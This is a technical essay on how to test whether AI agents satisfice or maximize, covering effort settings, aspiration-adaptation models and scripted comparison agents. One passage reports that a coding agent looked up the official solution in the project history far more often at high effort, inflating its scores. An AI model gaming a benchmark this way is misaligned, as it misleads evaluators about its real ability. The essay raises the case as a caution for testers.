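The idea comes from work on networks that infer hidden causes from data. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divided the loss from such inference into the amortization gap and an approximation gap, which remains because the permitted answers don't include the right one. Optimizing each answer separately closes only the amortization gap. Testers rely on the same comparison when they let an agent work longer on one program.

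As with forced continuation, the test needs a control that uses the same amount of computation on fresh attempts. For example, the control for one answer after eight units of thinking could be the best of eight answers after one unit each. The table gives the predictions for agents that improve their work in small steps.

| Source of the shortfall | One long attempt | Best of eight short attempts |
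|---|---|---|
| Amortization gap | Shortfall closes | Shortfall remains |
| Random error | Closes if thinking corrects errors | Shortfall mostly closes |
| Fixed aspiration level | Shortfall remains | Shortfall remains |
| Missing ability that thinking can't supply | Shortfall remains | Shortfall remains |

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias didn't change. An error that longer thinking fixes but averaging doesn't may therefore reflect an amortization gap.

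The last two rows of the table look alike, but the capability tests and the amount of thinking the agent uses can each separate them. An agent that has reached its aspiration level should stop with much of its thinking allowance left, while an agent that lacks an ability may use all of it and still fail.

The most informative experiment of this kind, from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), is a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the one that favours red. Pressing earns nothing in itself, so its only purpose is to gather evidence.

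The best possible strategy is known exactly and wins 67.8% of games, so the experimenters could divide each player's shortfall from that rate into two parts. They calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have won with the evidence the player gathered. If an ideal reasoner would win 62% of games with a model's evidence and the model wins 50%, the model loses 5.8 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 12 by misusing the evidence.

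Extended reasoning reduced the loss from misusing evidence by an average of 10.9 points across eight models, but reduced the loss from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0 points. The difference doesn't seem to come from too little thinking about which button to press, since gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the pressing rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. Every model gathered evidence less well than the human players, though several used it at least as well.

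A large part of the second loss therefore behaves like an amortization gap, since the same network avoids it when it has time to work through the evidence. The first loss mostly remains. An aspiration level for the result can't explain it, because the game fixes the number of presses and no player could stop early. To study stopping, a tester could let the player choose when to name a button and see whether extra reasoning changes how certain it is when it stops.

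The benefit of reasoning can depend on model size. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with and without reasoning, as agents that manage files by typing commands. Their rate of violations fell gradually with size when reasoning was off, but fell sharply between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when it was on. A tester who compared sizes only with reasoning on would not learn that the sharp drop depends on both size and reasoning, so it is safer to run every size both ways.

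### When more effort stops paying

Many models now have an effort setting, which could make the amortization test easy to run. However, recent results suggest that switching reasoning on often matters much more than increasing it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested this on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions. Moving from no reasoning to a budget of 8,192 tokens added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Among four models that were already reasoning, raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points.

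The larger budget had little effect partly because the models used only 7% to 20% of its 8,192 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 reasoning tokens per question at the lower setting and got the same score as it had without reasoning. Leaving most of the budget unused could reflect an aspiration level for confidence, a habitual length of reasoning, or a reasonable judgement that more thought wouldn't help. It doesn't show what the model would do if it actually thought for eight times as long.

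In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the model did use more tokens. They ran Kimi-K3 at four effort settings on customer service, programming and general tool use. Raising the effort from Low to High used another 0.99 million tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from High to Max used another 0.80 million with no measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change.

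This plateau counts against the idea that Kimi-K3 fell short at High only because it had thought too little. But the tasks end in success or failure, so an agent at its capability ceiling would produce the same plateau, and the plateau therefore doesn't show that the model was satisfied. An aspiration level for the result would also predict that the agent stops at about the same point on tasks it has solved, whatever the effort setting. But among tasks solved at both settings, Max cost 1.62 times as much as High.

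*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with eight models on four benchmarks. It examined tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so the lowest would have been enough. On one programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at the lowest setting to $1.24 at the highest, and the number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The setting seems to multiply the agent's work rather than set a limit that the agent reaches only on hard tasks.

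Some of the extra work was checking. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The setting may raise the amount of evidence an agent requires before it stops, which would be an aspiration level for certainty, or it may only raise a fixed effort budget. To distinguish these, the tester can give the agent a quick and trustworthy check of its result. An agent with an aspiration level for certainty should then stop early at every setting, while one with a fixed budget should keep working.

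The highest setting is also an unreliable estimate of the capability ceiling. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at its "xhigh" setting that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high". Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and in a check with four runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them. For all eight models on Terminal-Bench, starting at the lowest setting and retrying failures at the highest beat using the highest alone, with GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rising from 83.0% to 88.6%. An outside check of the first attempt determined whether the model got a second, so part of the gain comes from having two chances.

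More effort can improve a score without improving the agent's judgement. In the original version of the programming benchmark, the project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at the lowest effort setting and 75.0% at the highest. When the experimenters removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A tester who hadn't read the logs could have thought the extra effort was closing an amortization gap, when the model was looking up the solution more often.

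### What else changes with size and effort

**Training.** Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their data, training methods and age. Preet and colleagues found that models with more parameters were not always more accurate. Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, scored 62.4% on questions where the older Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 52.4%. If a newer model stops at a higher result, its training may have raised its aspiration level by rewarding higher results. Models can also differ in habitual effort, as the coding agents did in their transcript budgets. Changing the thinking time of a single network avoids these differences, which is the main reason to prefer it to comparing models of different sizes.

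Effort settings complicate the comparison because companies build them in different ways, several of which Sun and colleagues describe. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. Kimi K3's training penalized runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Inkling was trained with rewards that subtracted a penalty for each token, and its input included the effort value. Raising the setting may therefore lengthen an effort budget in Kimi K3 and reduce the per-token penalty that Inkling's behavior reflects. A better result at higher effort would suggest a fixed effort budget in Kimi K3, but in Inkling it would suggest that the model stops when the expected gain from more thinking no longer exceeds the penalty.

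A test's maximum score can falsely produce two of the three patterns. If 8 of 100 tasks have faulty answer keys, no model can score more than 92, and models of very different ability may all appear to stop there. The gap also has to shrink near the maximum, because little room for error remains. Wang left arithmetic out of the analysis because every reasoning model was already at the top. Speed-up is a better measure here than pass rate, if the fastest known version is much faster than what the models usually deliver.

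An agent may not use all the thinking it is allowed, so the tester should record the amount used as well as the limit. Switching reasoning off doesn't always work. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when Preet and colleagues asked for no reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that stopped it. An agent can also make up for thinking less before each action by taking more actions, so the tester has to count both. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort.

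A small experiment can deal with most of these problems at once. The tester runs two model sizes from one family, each with reasoning off and on, and with a stated target of either 65 or 75 points. With 30 runs for each of the eight conditions, this takes 240 runs. If the agent takes its aspiration level from the target, every version able to reach 75 should stop at 65 when the target is 65 and at 75 when the target is 75, and size and thinking should not otherwise affect where it stops. If the shortfall is an amortization gap, turning reasoning on should raise the results at both targets, and changing the target should make little difference.

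## Testing for a threshold that moves with experience

Most of the tests so far assume that an agent's aspiration level stays fixed unless someone changes the target. If the level instead rises after good results and falls after bad ones, the agent may accept an offer of 60 on one task and refuse it on the next. A tester who ignores the order of the tasks will mistake this for random error. Higher payoffs can also raise the level, much as they raise a maximizer's stopping value. A more capable model may have a higher level because its past results were better, which is one way the fixed-fraction pattern can arise. To recognize such an agent, a tester needs a rule for how the level moves.

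### Selten's theory

Reinhard Selten worked out the most detailed rule with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and restated it more formally in 1998. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, set it out for an agent with several goals that have no common scale. Instead of trading one goal off against another, the agent follows a procedure:

1. It sets an aspiration level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency.
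2. If it can meet all the levels at once, it tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal and leaves the others alone. If that is impossible, it tries the next most urgent.
3. If it cannot meet all the levels at once, it lowers one of them. A fixed rule determines which goal gives way, a step that the theory calls retreat.

Suppose a programming agent wants a twofold speed-up and a 20% cut in memory use. Speed is more urgent, so the agent lowers its memory target when it cannot meet both. On an easy program, it meets both targets and raises its speed target to 2.5. On a hard program, it cannot meet both, so it settles for a 10% cut in memory use. A tester who recorded only memory use would see the agent's standard change from program to program without seeing why, and a tester who recorded only speed might not notice that the agent had lowered its memory target.

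The theory is falsifiable because it predicts that the agent will lower the same goal every time. The tester can vary how much speed the agent would have to give up to keep the 20% memory cut. A maximizer that weighs the two goals should accept a slightly slower program when that saves a lot of memory. An agent that follows the theory lowers its aspiration level for memory savings no matter how little speed it would have to give up.

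### The averaging rule

With a single goal, the only question is how far the level moves after each result. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, let it follow the agent's own payoffs. The simplest rule of this kind is

A′ = λA + (1 − λ) × payoff,

where A is the present level, A′ is the next one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent holds on to the old level.

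If λ = 0.8 and the aspiration level starts at 60, a payoff of 90 raises the level to 66, and a second one raises it to 70.8. Two payoffs of 30 would instead lower it from 60 to 54 and then to 49.2. The agent therefore refuses an offer of 60 after the two high payoffs but accepts the same offer after the two low ones.

In Karandikar and colleagues' model, the level determines whether a player changes its behaviour, not whether it accepts an offer. Two players repeatedly play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its level, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. Small random shocks occasionally move the level. Karandikar and colleagues show that if levels adjust slowly and shocks are rare, both players end up cooperating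 most of the time. A tester can also look for this kind of switching in a programming agent. After good results, the agent should drop a method that yields a middling speed-up, but after bad results it should keep using that method.

The rule also has to specify what counts as a payoff. If only accepted offers count and no points are subtracted for searching, the level can never fall, because the agent accepts nothing below it. If each draw subtracts points from the payoff, the level can fall. The average results below are for offers spread evenly between 0 and 100, with 2 points subtracted per draw.

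| Present level | Draws | Offer accepted | Net payoff | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 | Rises |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 | Stays |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 | Falls |

The level settles around 80, which is the maximizer's reservation value at this cost. The match doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because the reservation value always equals the expected net payoff of optimal search. Simon's suggestion that adaptive aspiration levels might match optimal search is therefore correct for this rule. With λ = 0.8, luck would still typically push the level 3 or 4 points to either side of 80, and a tester who pooled the tasks would mistake that variation for noise.

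The two agents behave differently just after a change in payoffs. If all payoffs become four times as large and a draw still costs 2 points, a maximizer that knows this immediately raises its threshold from 80 to 90 in the original units. The averaging agent keeps its threshold at 80 points, which are now worth only 20 in the original units. Its threshold climbs from there, on average to about 71 after ten tasks and 86 after twenty. A tester who recorded only the first tasks would see the agent become less demanding at higher stakes, while one who began recording at the twentieth would see nearly the maximizer's response.

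### The history test

To find out whether the level moves, the tester gives the agent the same program in two groups of runs, after it has worked on several programs that allow large speed-ups in one group and only small ones in the other. An agent with a moving level should stop at a higher speed-up on the shared program if the earlier programs allowed large speed-ups. An agent with a fixed level, a fixed effort budget or a constant temperature should behave the same way in both groups.

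A language model's parameters do not change between sessions, so the history has to come earlier in the same session or in notes that the scaffold carries over. Both histories should contain the same number of tasks and about the same amount of text. Otherwise, an agent with a transcript budget may stop sooner after the longer history because it has less budget left. The common program should follow immediately, because under the averaging rule with λ = 0.8, any difference between the two groups' levels halves after about three payoffs that are the same in both.

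The experiment can be small. If the agent follows its aspiration level four times out of five, 20 runs per group should produce about 16 refusals of the offer of 60 after the rich history and about 4 after the poor one.

### A maximizer that learns what is on offer

A difference between the groups does not by itself show an aspiration level, since a maximizer that is still learning what offers to expect can behave the same way. Suppose the maximizer knows that all offers come from one of two pools, which are initially equally likely. In the good pool, 80% of offers are worth 90 points and the rest 30, and in the bad pool the proportions are reversed. Each further draw deducts 10 points. After payoffs of 90 on two earlier tasks, the maximizer is 94% sure that the pool is good. If it now holds an offer of 60, another draw gains 23 points on average before the deduction, so it refuses the 60.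 After two payoffs of 30, another draw gains only 7 before the deduction, so it takes the 60.

The tester can avoid this problem by telling the agent the distribution of offers and checking that it has understood, for example by asking how likely the next offer is to exceed 60. A maximizer that knows the distribution has nothing to learn about it from earlier payoffs, so its threshold no longer depends on them. An agent might answer correctly without using the distribution to decide when to stop, so it also helps to change the stated distribution in some runs and see whether the threshold changes with it.

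Reversing the order of the payoffs provides a second check. The table shows what four agents do with the offer of 60.

| Agent | After 90, 90 | After 30, 30 | After 30, 90 | After 90, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging level, starting at 60 | Refuses | Takes | Refuses | Takes |
| Maximizer learning about the pool | Refuses | Takes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Maximizer told that the pool is good | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
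| Fixed aspiration level of 55 | Takes | Takes | Takes | Takes |

After one payoff of 90 and one of 30, in either order, the learner is undecided between the pools. The averaging rule gives the latest payoff more weight, so the level is 61.2 in the third column and 58.8 in the fourth. That gap is too small to measure reliably, but five payoffs of 30 followed by five of 90 would bring the level to 73.6, and the reverse order would bring it to 46.4. The agent must also know that the pool stays the same, because a maximizer that thinks the pool might change has good reason to give recent offers more weight.

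In *Rational Choice Overload*, de Lara and Dean (2024) ran a search experiment that controlled what people believed about the options. Their model allows a searcher's threshold to depend on everything seen so far and on the size of the choice set. The 621 participants could keep an option worth 6 points or uncover up to 20 others, one at a time, each written as a sum in words. One group knew that all the options in a round came from either a good or a bad distribution, so the early ones gave information about the rest. The control group knew that every round used the average of the two distributions and that the values already seen didn't help predict later ones. Anyone who got a comprehension question wrong more than twice had to leave, which removed 143 people.

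In the first group, low values made people give up sooner. The probability of having stopped by a given point was about 40 percentage points lower when people were certain that the distribution was good than when they were certain that it was bad. In the control group, the same measure of belief did not predict stopping. This suggests that people's thresholds moved mainly because their expectations did, and not because bad offers had lowered their standards. However, another measure, which combines beliefs with the number of options left, still predicted stopping in the control group, though much more weakly.

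A searcher that knows the distribution of offers and has a constant search cost stops early only because it has found something good. A searcher that is still learning the distribution can stop because it has just seen something bad. So can an agent whose aspiration level averages its payoffs, if the offers it turns down count as payoffs. For example, an agent with a level of 60 turns down an offer of 55, which lowers its level to 59. An offer of 30 then lowers the level to about 53, and the agent goes back to the 55. Stopping right after a bad result therefore suggests that the threshold depends on history, but doesn't show whether the agent is learning the distribution or has an aspiration level.

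Fatigue can have a similar effect. De Lara and Dean show that if each look takes more effort than the last, a maximizer's threshold falls during the search, even if it learns nothing. Their data also fit this explanation, which is another reason to give both groups histories of equal length.

### Measuring the level as it moves

Stopping decisions show only whether the level is above or below the current offer. Van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer’s Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, measured the level directly by asking 428 people for the most they would pay for an unnamed product. They answered before the first shop and again after each shop they left without buying. After a person answers, the computer draws a random price, and the person must buy at that price if it is no higher than their stated maximum. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully, because overstating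 the maximum risks a bad purchase and understating it risks missing a good one.

For a buyer, a lower maximum price is a higher aspiration. When the lowest price seen was above the person's maximum, the maximum rose by 35 cents for each euro of the difference. When the lowest price was below it, the maximum fell by 78 cents per euro. The maximum also drifted down slightly. With this drift included, someone willing to pay €250 would move to about €256 if the lowest price seen was €290, and to about €210 if it was €210. Aspirations seemed to rise faster after success than they fell after failure, although the difference between the two rates is only weakly significant.

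These results show that the level moves during a search, but not why. Participants did not know the distribution of prices, so a maximizer would also have revised its maximum as it learned. Van Baal's model fitted better than a constant level or a simple approximation to a learning maximizer, but he does not regard that comparison as conclusive. He also notes conflicting evidence on whether levels carry over from one search to the next. The history test depends on this carry-over, so the level may still move within a task even if the test finds no difference.

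The same method could work for a programming agent. After each attempt, the tester copies the session, as Zhang and colleagues did, and asks the copy for the lowest speed-up it would accept now. The tester then draws a finished program at random. If its speed-up meets that minimum, the copy must submit the program. Otherwise, the copy continues its own work.

### Evidence for Selten's procedure

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2008), in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, gave people a planning tool that showed whether the set of aspiration levels they chose was feasible. The levels mostly changed as aspiration adaptation theory predicts. In many cases they then hardly moved for several periods, during which an adaptive level looks fixed. Some people departed from the theory at that point to look for a more profitable state.

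Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 53 people how they would buy a television when prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200 and each shop visited costs 15. The best rule is to buy at the first price of 789 or less. Nobody gave that rule, though several came close with 800. Five judges sorted the answers, and on average they put 27.6 of them in a category that fits Selten's theory, where the buyer accepts any price below X but takes the cheapest seen after Y shops. Other participants wrote programs for the same task, and the judges put an average of 29.2 of the 41 programs in this category.

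This is weaker support than the counts suggest. X and Y can both be fixed before the search begins, so the rule may be a plain threshold with a deadline. A person's threshold would then be the same after a string of low prices as after a string of high ones. Rosenfeld and Kraus did not vary people's histories. The judges also disagreed about some categories. For example, one counted three people who used price alone, and another counted 14.

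In a second task, people set the price and quality of a product, and most dealt with one first, usually price. This fits the idea of urgency. But few of the programs written for this task later lowered a level they had already set. Rosenfeld and Kraus think the programmers saw no conflict between the two goals and so had no reason to lower either one.

They also examined negotiations over job contracts and a tobacco treaty. People raised or lowered only about 1.3 terms per offer, close to the theory's prediction of one change at a time. However, two automated negotiators did much the same, and neither was based on Selten's theory. Changing one thing at a time is therefore poor evidence that an agent has aspiration levels. The tester also needs to see which goal the agent relaxes and whether it is always the same one.

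Failure also does not always lower an agent's aspiration level. *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011) describes an experiment in which sellers who could not reach their profit aspiration had to change their sales, their beliefs about the competitor or the aspiration itself. A programming agent that misses its target could likewise try another method or conclude that its measurements are wrong, so the tester should record what the agent tries and expects as well as what it accepts.

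### Learning programs and trained agents

Researchers have built many learning programs with moving aspiration levels. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011), the level is a running average of payoffs, and each program keeps its action while its payoff meets that level and changes it otherwise. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) gives a reinforcement learner the averaging rule above, with α in place of 1 − λ. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* describes an algorithm that searches for a suitable payoff threshold and a behaviour that sustains it.

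Designers gave these programs their aspiration levels, so the programs don't show that training gives an agent one on its own. The experiments with people don't show this either. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues studied come closer, since they were language models with different histories at the same step. For most of these agents, a run of useless results hardly changed when they answered, so there was no sign that failure had lowered their standards. But they had only eight actions, and a useless search result isn't the same as a low payoff.

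Measurement noise may matter more for programming agents than for the learners in this literature. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), earlier work on aspiration-based learning had not examined noisy payoffs. Under the averaging rule with λ = 0.8, one faulty reading of 30 instead of 60 lowers the aspiration level by 6 points. A tester who used the true speed-ups would see the level drop for no apparent reason, so the analysis has to use the speed-ups the agent measured.

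### Fixing the rule in advance

If the aspiration level may move in any way, no result can count against the claim that the agent has one. Suppose an agent takes an offer of 40, refuses one of 70 and then takes one of 55. Levels of 35, 75 and 50 fit these choices, and a tester can find levels that fit any other sequence of choices.

The averaging rule is testable because each new level must lie between the old level and the latest payoff. If an agent refuses 60, its level is above 60. If it then receives 90, its level must stay above 60, whatever the value of λ. If the agent next accepts 55, either the rule is wrong for that agent or the agent has made an error. Random shocks to the level, as in Karandikar and colleagues' model, could explain any single contradiction, so the tester has to state beforehand how often they may occur. If the stated rate is 5% of tasks, contradictions in 30% of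 tasks count against the rule.

The tester can use one experiment to estimate λ and the starting level, then test the rule with a second. After two payoffs of 90 or two of 30, the rule predicts thresholds that differ by 60 × (1 − λ²). If the tester measures thresholds of 70.8 and 49.2, the difference is 21.6, so λ is 0.8 and the starting level was 60. With no further fitting, the rule then predicts thresholds of 73.6 and 46.4 for the two histories of ten payoffs described earlier. Thresholds of about 60 after both histories would refute the rule.

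The choice of formula matters too. *Aspiration Adaptation*, a comparison of models of how firms' aspirations change, found that two alternatives fitted better than the original formula, which Richard Cyert and James March proposed in 1963. Both alternatives let results above the level have a different effect from results below it, as van Baal's model does. A tester may well want that flexibility, but a more flexible rule will usually fit old data better, so the tester has to check it on new runs. The tester should also decide beforehand whether rejected offers count as payoffs and whether the level resets when a new task starts.

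To test Selten's theory, the tester has to write down in advance the agent's goals, their order of urgency and which goal gives way. Otherwise, if a programming agent lowers its aspiration level for memory on one program and for speed on the next, the tester can work out the order afterwards and call both changes retreats. If the tester had named memory in advance, the second change would count as a failed prediction.

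## Checking the tests on agents whose rule is known

A tester should first run the test on agents programmed to follow each of the five rules, because a test used only on agents with unknown rules could give wrong answers indefinitely without anyone noticing. If the test indicates an aspiration level in a scripted maximizer, it needs to be fixed before anyone uses it on a language model.

### Building the comparison set

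The known agents should be hard to tell apart by their results alone. With offers spread evenly between 0 and 100, these five scripts all average 90:

- The satisficer takes the first offer of at least 80.
- The noisy maximizer sees a large number of offers at once and picks one by the softmax rule, at a temperature of 10.
- The priced stopper loses 2 points per draw and stops at its reservation value, which it recalculates when costs or payoffs change.
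- The agent with a fixed effort budget draws nine offers and keeps the best.
- The agent with a capability ceiling cannot produce anything above 90, and always gets there.

Each script needs several settings. Softmax choosers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 20 average about 95, 90 and 81, and a test that works only at temperature 20 is of little use on a capable model. Some copies of each agent should also choose at random in 5% or 10% of their decisions, because real agents make occasional mistakes.

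Scripts are still tidier than trained agents, so the set should include networks that imitate them. The tester records a script's decisions in many situations and trains a network to predict each decision from what the script had seen. The tester then knows the network's rule but not how the network carries it out. The records have to cover many costs and payoffs. At a cost of 2 per draw, the satisficer and the priced stopper make identical decisions, so a network trained only on records from that cost would get the same data from either script. It would probably keep stopping at 80 after the payoffs quadrupled, whichever script it had copied.

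Including agents that follow none of the five rules also helps show how often a test wrongly assigns them one. A good candidate is the quantilizer, which picks at random from a fixed top percentage of its options. A quantilizer that uses the top 20% of these offers picks evenly between 80 and 100, averages 90 and never takes a 60, just like the satisficer. If the maximum offer is raised to 120, the lowest offer the quantilizer takes rises to 96, while the satisficer still accepts an 80.

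### Agents designed around a target

Researchers have already built agents with targets for other purposes, and a tester can reuse them. Many work on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to learn the average reward of each. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives the agent a threshold and a required degree of certainty, so it can settle on an arm once it is, say, 95% sure that the arm is good enough. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, 2024) describes an algorithm called SELECT, which uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a promising arm, keeps sampling that arm, and checks whether a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold. If some arm meets the threshold, SELECT's expected total shortfall from the threshold stays below a fixed limit, however long the algorithm runs.

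Bandit researchers use two scores that together make a quick test for an aspiration level. Regret adds up how far each choice fell short of the best arm, while satisficing regret adds up only how far it fell short of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the agent settles on an arm that pays 0.7 on average when another pays 0.9. After 1,000 choices, its regret is 200 and its satisficing regret is zero. Regret that keeps growing at a steady rate while satisficing regret stays flat suggests that the agent has an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) relies mainly on ordinary regret so that it can compare satisficing and optimizing methods on the same measure.

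The threshold must be low enough for more than one arm to meet it. The main results of *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) assume a level at which satisficing and optimizing coincide, and an agent with such a level can't serve as a check because no test could distinguish it from a maximizer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) extends the same approach to neural networks. Its agent resumes exploring when the value of its action falls below the aspiration level. The tester can therefore make the agent's favourite option worse, which should restart exploration, and then make a different option better, which should not.

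Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed a planner that tries to bring its expected total into a chosen range and doesn't maximize anything. It has a model of its environment, from which it works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect after each action. With a single quantity, each step goes roughly like this:

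1. The planner picks any action it likes, for example one that seems safe.
2. If that action can lead to totals in the target range, the planner takes it.
3. Otherwise, it finds a second action that misses the range in the opposite direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the range.

Suppose the target total is 10, the first action can lead to totals between 0 and 8, and the second to totals between 12 and 20. The planner takes each action half the time, aiming for a total of 8 after the first and 12 after the second. Its average total is exactly 10, as Dima and colleagues guarantee for any feasible target. But no single run has to end at 10, so a tester who looked for totals clustered there would not find them.

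This planner may also turn down a better outcome. If its range initially extends up to the best possible total, the planner is a kind of satisficer at that point, but the range can shrink during the task until it excludes that total. A simple check is to offer the agent a free gain once it has reached its target. A maximizer always takes it, a satisficer may or may not, and an agent that aims for an exact value refuses it.

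### How closely trained agents hold their targets

The planner's guarantee depends on knowing the environment. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, tried to train networks to reach a set average return without that knowledge. According to *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an online account of the project, the results were promising in bandit problems but not in small simulated worlds.

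The main difficulty is that an agent needs more accurate estimates to hold a target than to maximize. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 20, and a network estimates them at 5 and 10. A maximizer still chooses correctly because the estimates rank the options correctly. An agent that wants an average of 15 should take each option half the time, but it estimates that even the better option falls short of 15, so it always takes that option and gets 20. In one of the bandit experiments, the agent collected as much as it could at the start of each episode, overshot its target, and later learned to avoid rewards towards the end. A tester who saw only the early part of an episode would call it a maximizer.

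A more common approach is to train a network on recorded runs, along with how much reward each run went on to earn. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced the best-known version. At each step, the network receives the reward still to be earned and predicts the action that the recorded agent took. To use the trained network, one enters a target, say 100, and subtracts each reward as it arrives. In the original experiments, the target and the result were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some.

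Large misses are possible even when the correlation is high. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, gave such policies seven targets per task, on a scale from 0 for the lowest target to 100 for the highest. The table shows the range of average misses across tasks.

| Tasks | Decision Transformer | Tanaka and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve simulated-robot datasets | 7 to 37 points | 2 to 36 points |
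| Four Atari games | 20 to 184 points | 10 to 41 points |

On one of the robot tasks, the original design kept earning reward at nearly the same rate after passing its target, whatever the target was. Tanaka and colleagues found that the network gave very little weight to the target input, and their version forces the network to use it. A tester who used the original design as an example of an agent with a target might therefore blame the test for not detecting one.

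Targets at the edge of the training data cause a different problem. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, trained a network to reach any requested score in the video game Pong, with later points counting for less. For requests between −4 and 2, its average came within 0.25 of the target, even though the negative targets required it to let its opponent score. When asked for 4, it reached only 2.26, probably because it had seen too few games with such high scores. This shortfall would look like a capability ceiling to someone who didn't know how the network was trained.

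When rewards are random, giving an agent a high target can lower its average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a policy asked for a high return favours actions that sometimes pay a lot over actions that pay well on average. Suppose one action always pays 50, while another pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In every recorded run that earned 100, the agent took the gamble, so a policy asked for 100 also gambles and averages 10. Before using a trained agent as a known satisficer, the tester should plot its results against its targets and use only the range where the two agree.

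### Language models asked to hold a quantity

A tester can give a language model its target in words. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now old, to keep a quantity near 100 for 100 steps, with ten runs per model. The quantity drifted at random, and at each step the model chose how much to add. Each added unit earned a point, but at every step where the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of distance.

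Both models mostly held a single quantity close to its target. This doesn't show that they were satisficing, since the penalties would keep a maximizer near the target too.

When the models had to manage two independent quantities, they often started well and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for about 40 steps but ended with one of them 227 above its target. In another, it kept raising the amount it added to one quantity, usually by five, until that quantity was almost 11,000 too high. Near the end, it was adding 325 units at a time, which earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of more than 100,000.

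Neither an aspiration level near 100 nor maximizing the stated score explains this run, and random errors would not grow so regularly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent actions, or falling back on maximizing a single number. They picked these runs as illustrations and don't report how often each failure occurred. A tester who uses only short tasks could miss such a drift, so it is worth repeating an early test at the end of a long session. A script that adds five more each time than it did the time before would also be useful in the comparison set.

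### Training on a pass mark

Many training tasks for programming agents are graded pass or fail, which gives the agent no reason to exceed the pass mark. The earlier model started out delivering a twofold speed-up nine times as often as a threefold one, and its training penalized moves away from that starting point. Larger rewards for speed eventually made the threefold version its usual choice. But if any speed-up of at least 2.0 passes, both versions earn the same reward, so the best policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio no matter how large the reward for passing is.

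A pass mark can even favour the worse result. One way to train on it is to imitate the runs that passed, which multiplies the probability of each action by

P(success after this action) / P(success overall).

The safe rewrite from the earlier example then gains more than the risky one. The safe rewrite always doubles the speed, while the risky one has a higher average speed-up but fails one time in ten. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces failures of this method to this kind of mismatch between what counts as success in training and what the evaluation measures.

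The agent may learn to stop above the pass mark. If the pass mark is a speed-up of 2.0 and measured speed-ups vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a program with a true speed-up of 2.0 passes half the time, one with 2.1 passes 84% of the time and one with 2.2 passes 98% of the time. Training should therefore push the agent to about 2.2, and a tester who looks only at 2.0 may miss the jump.

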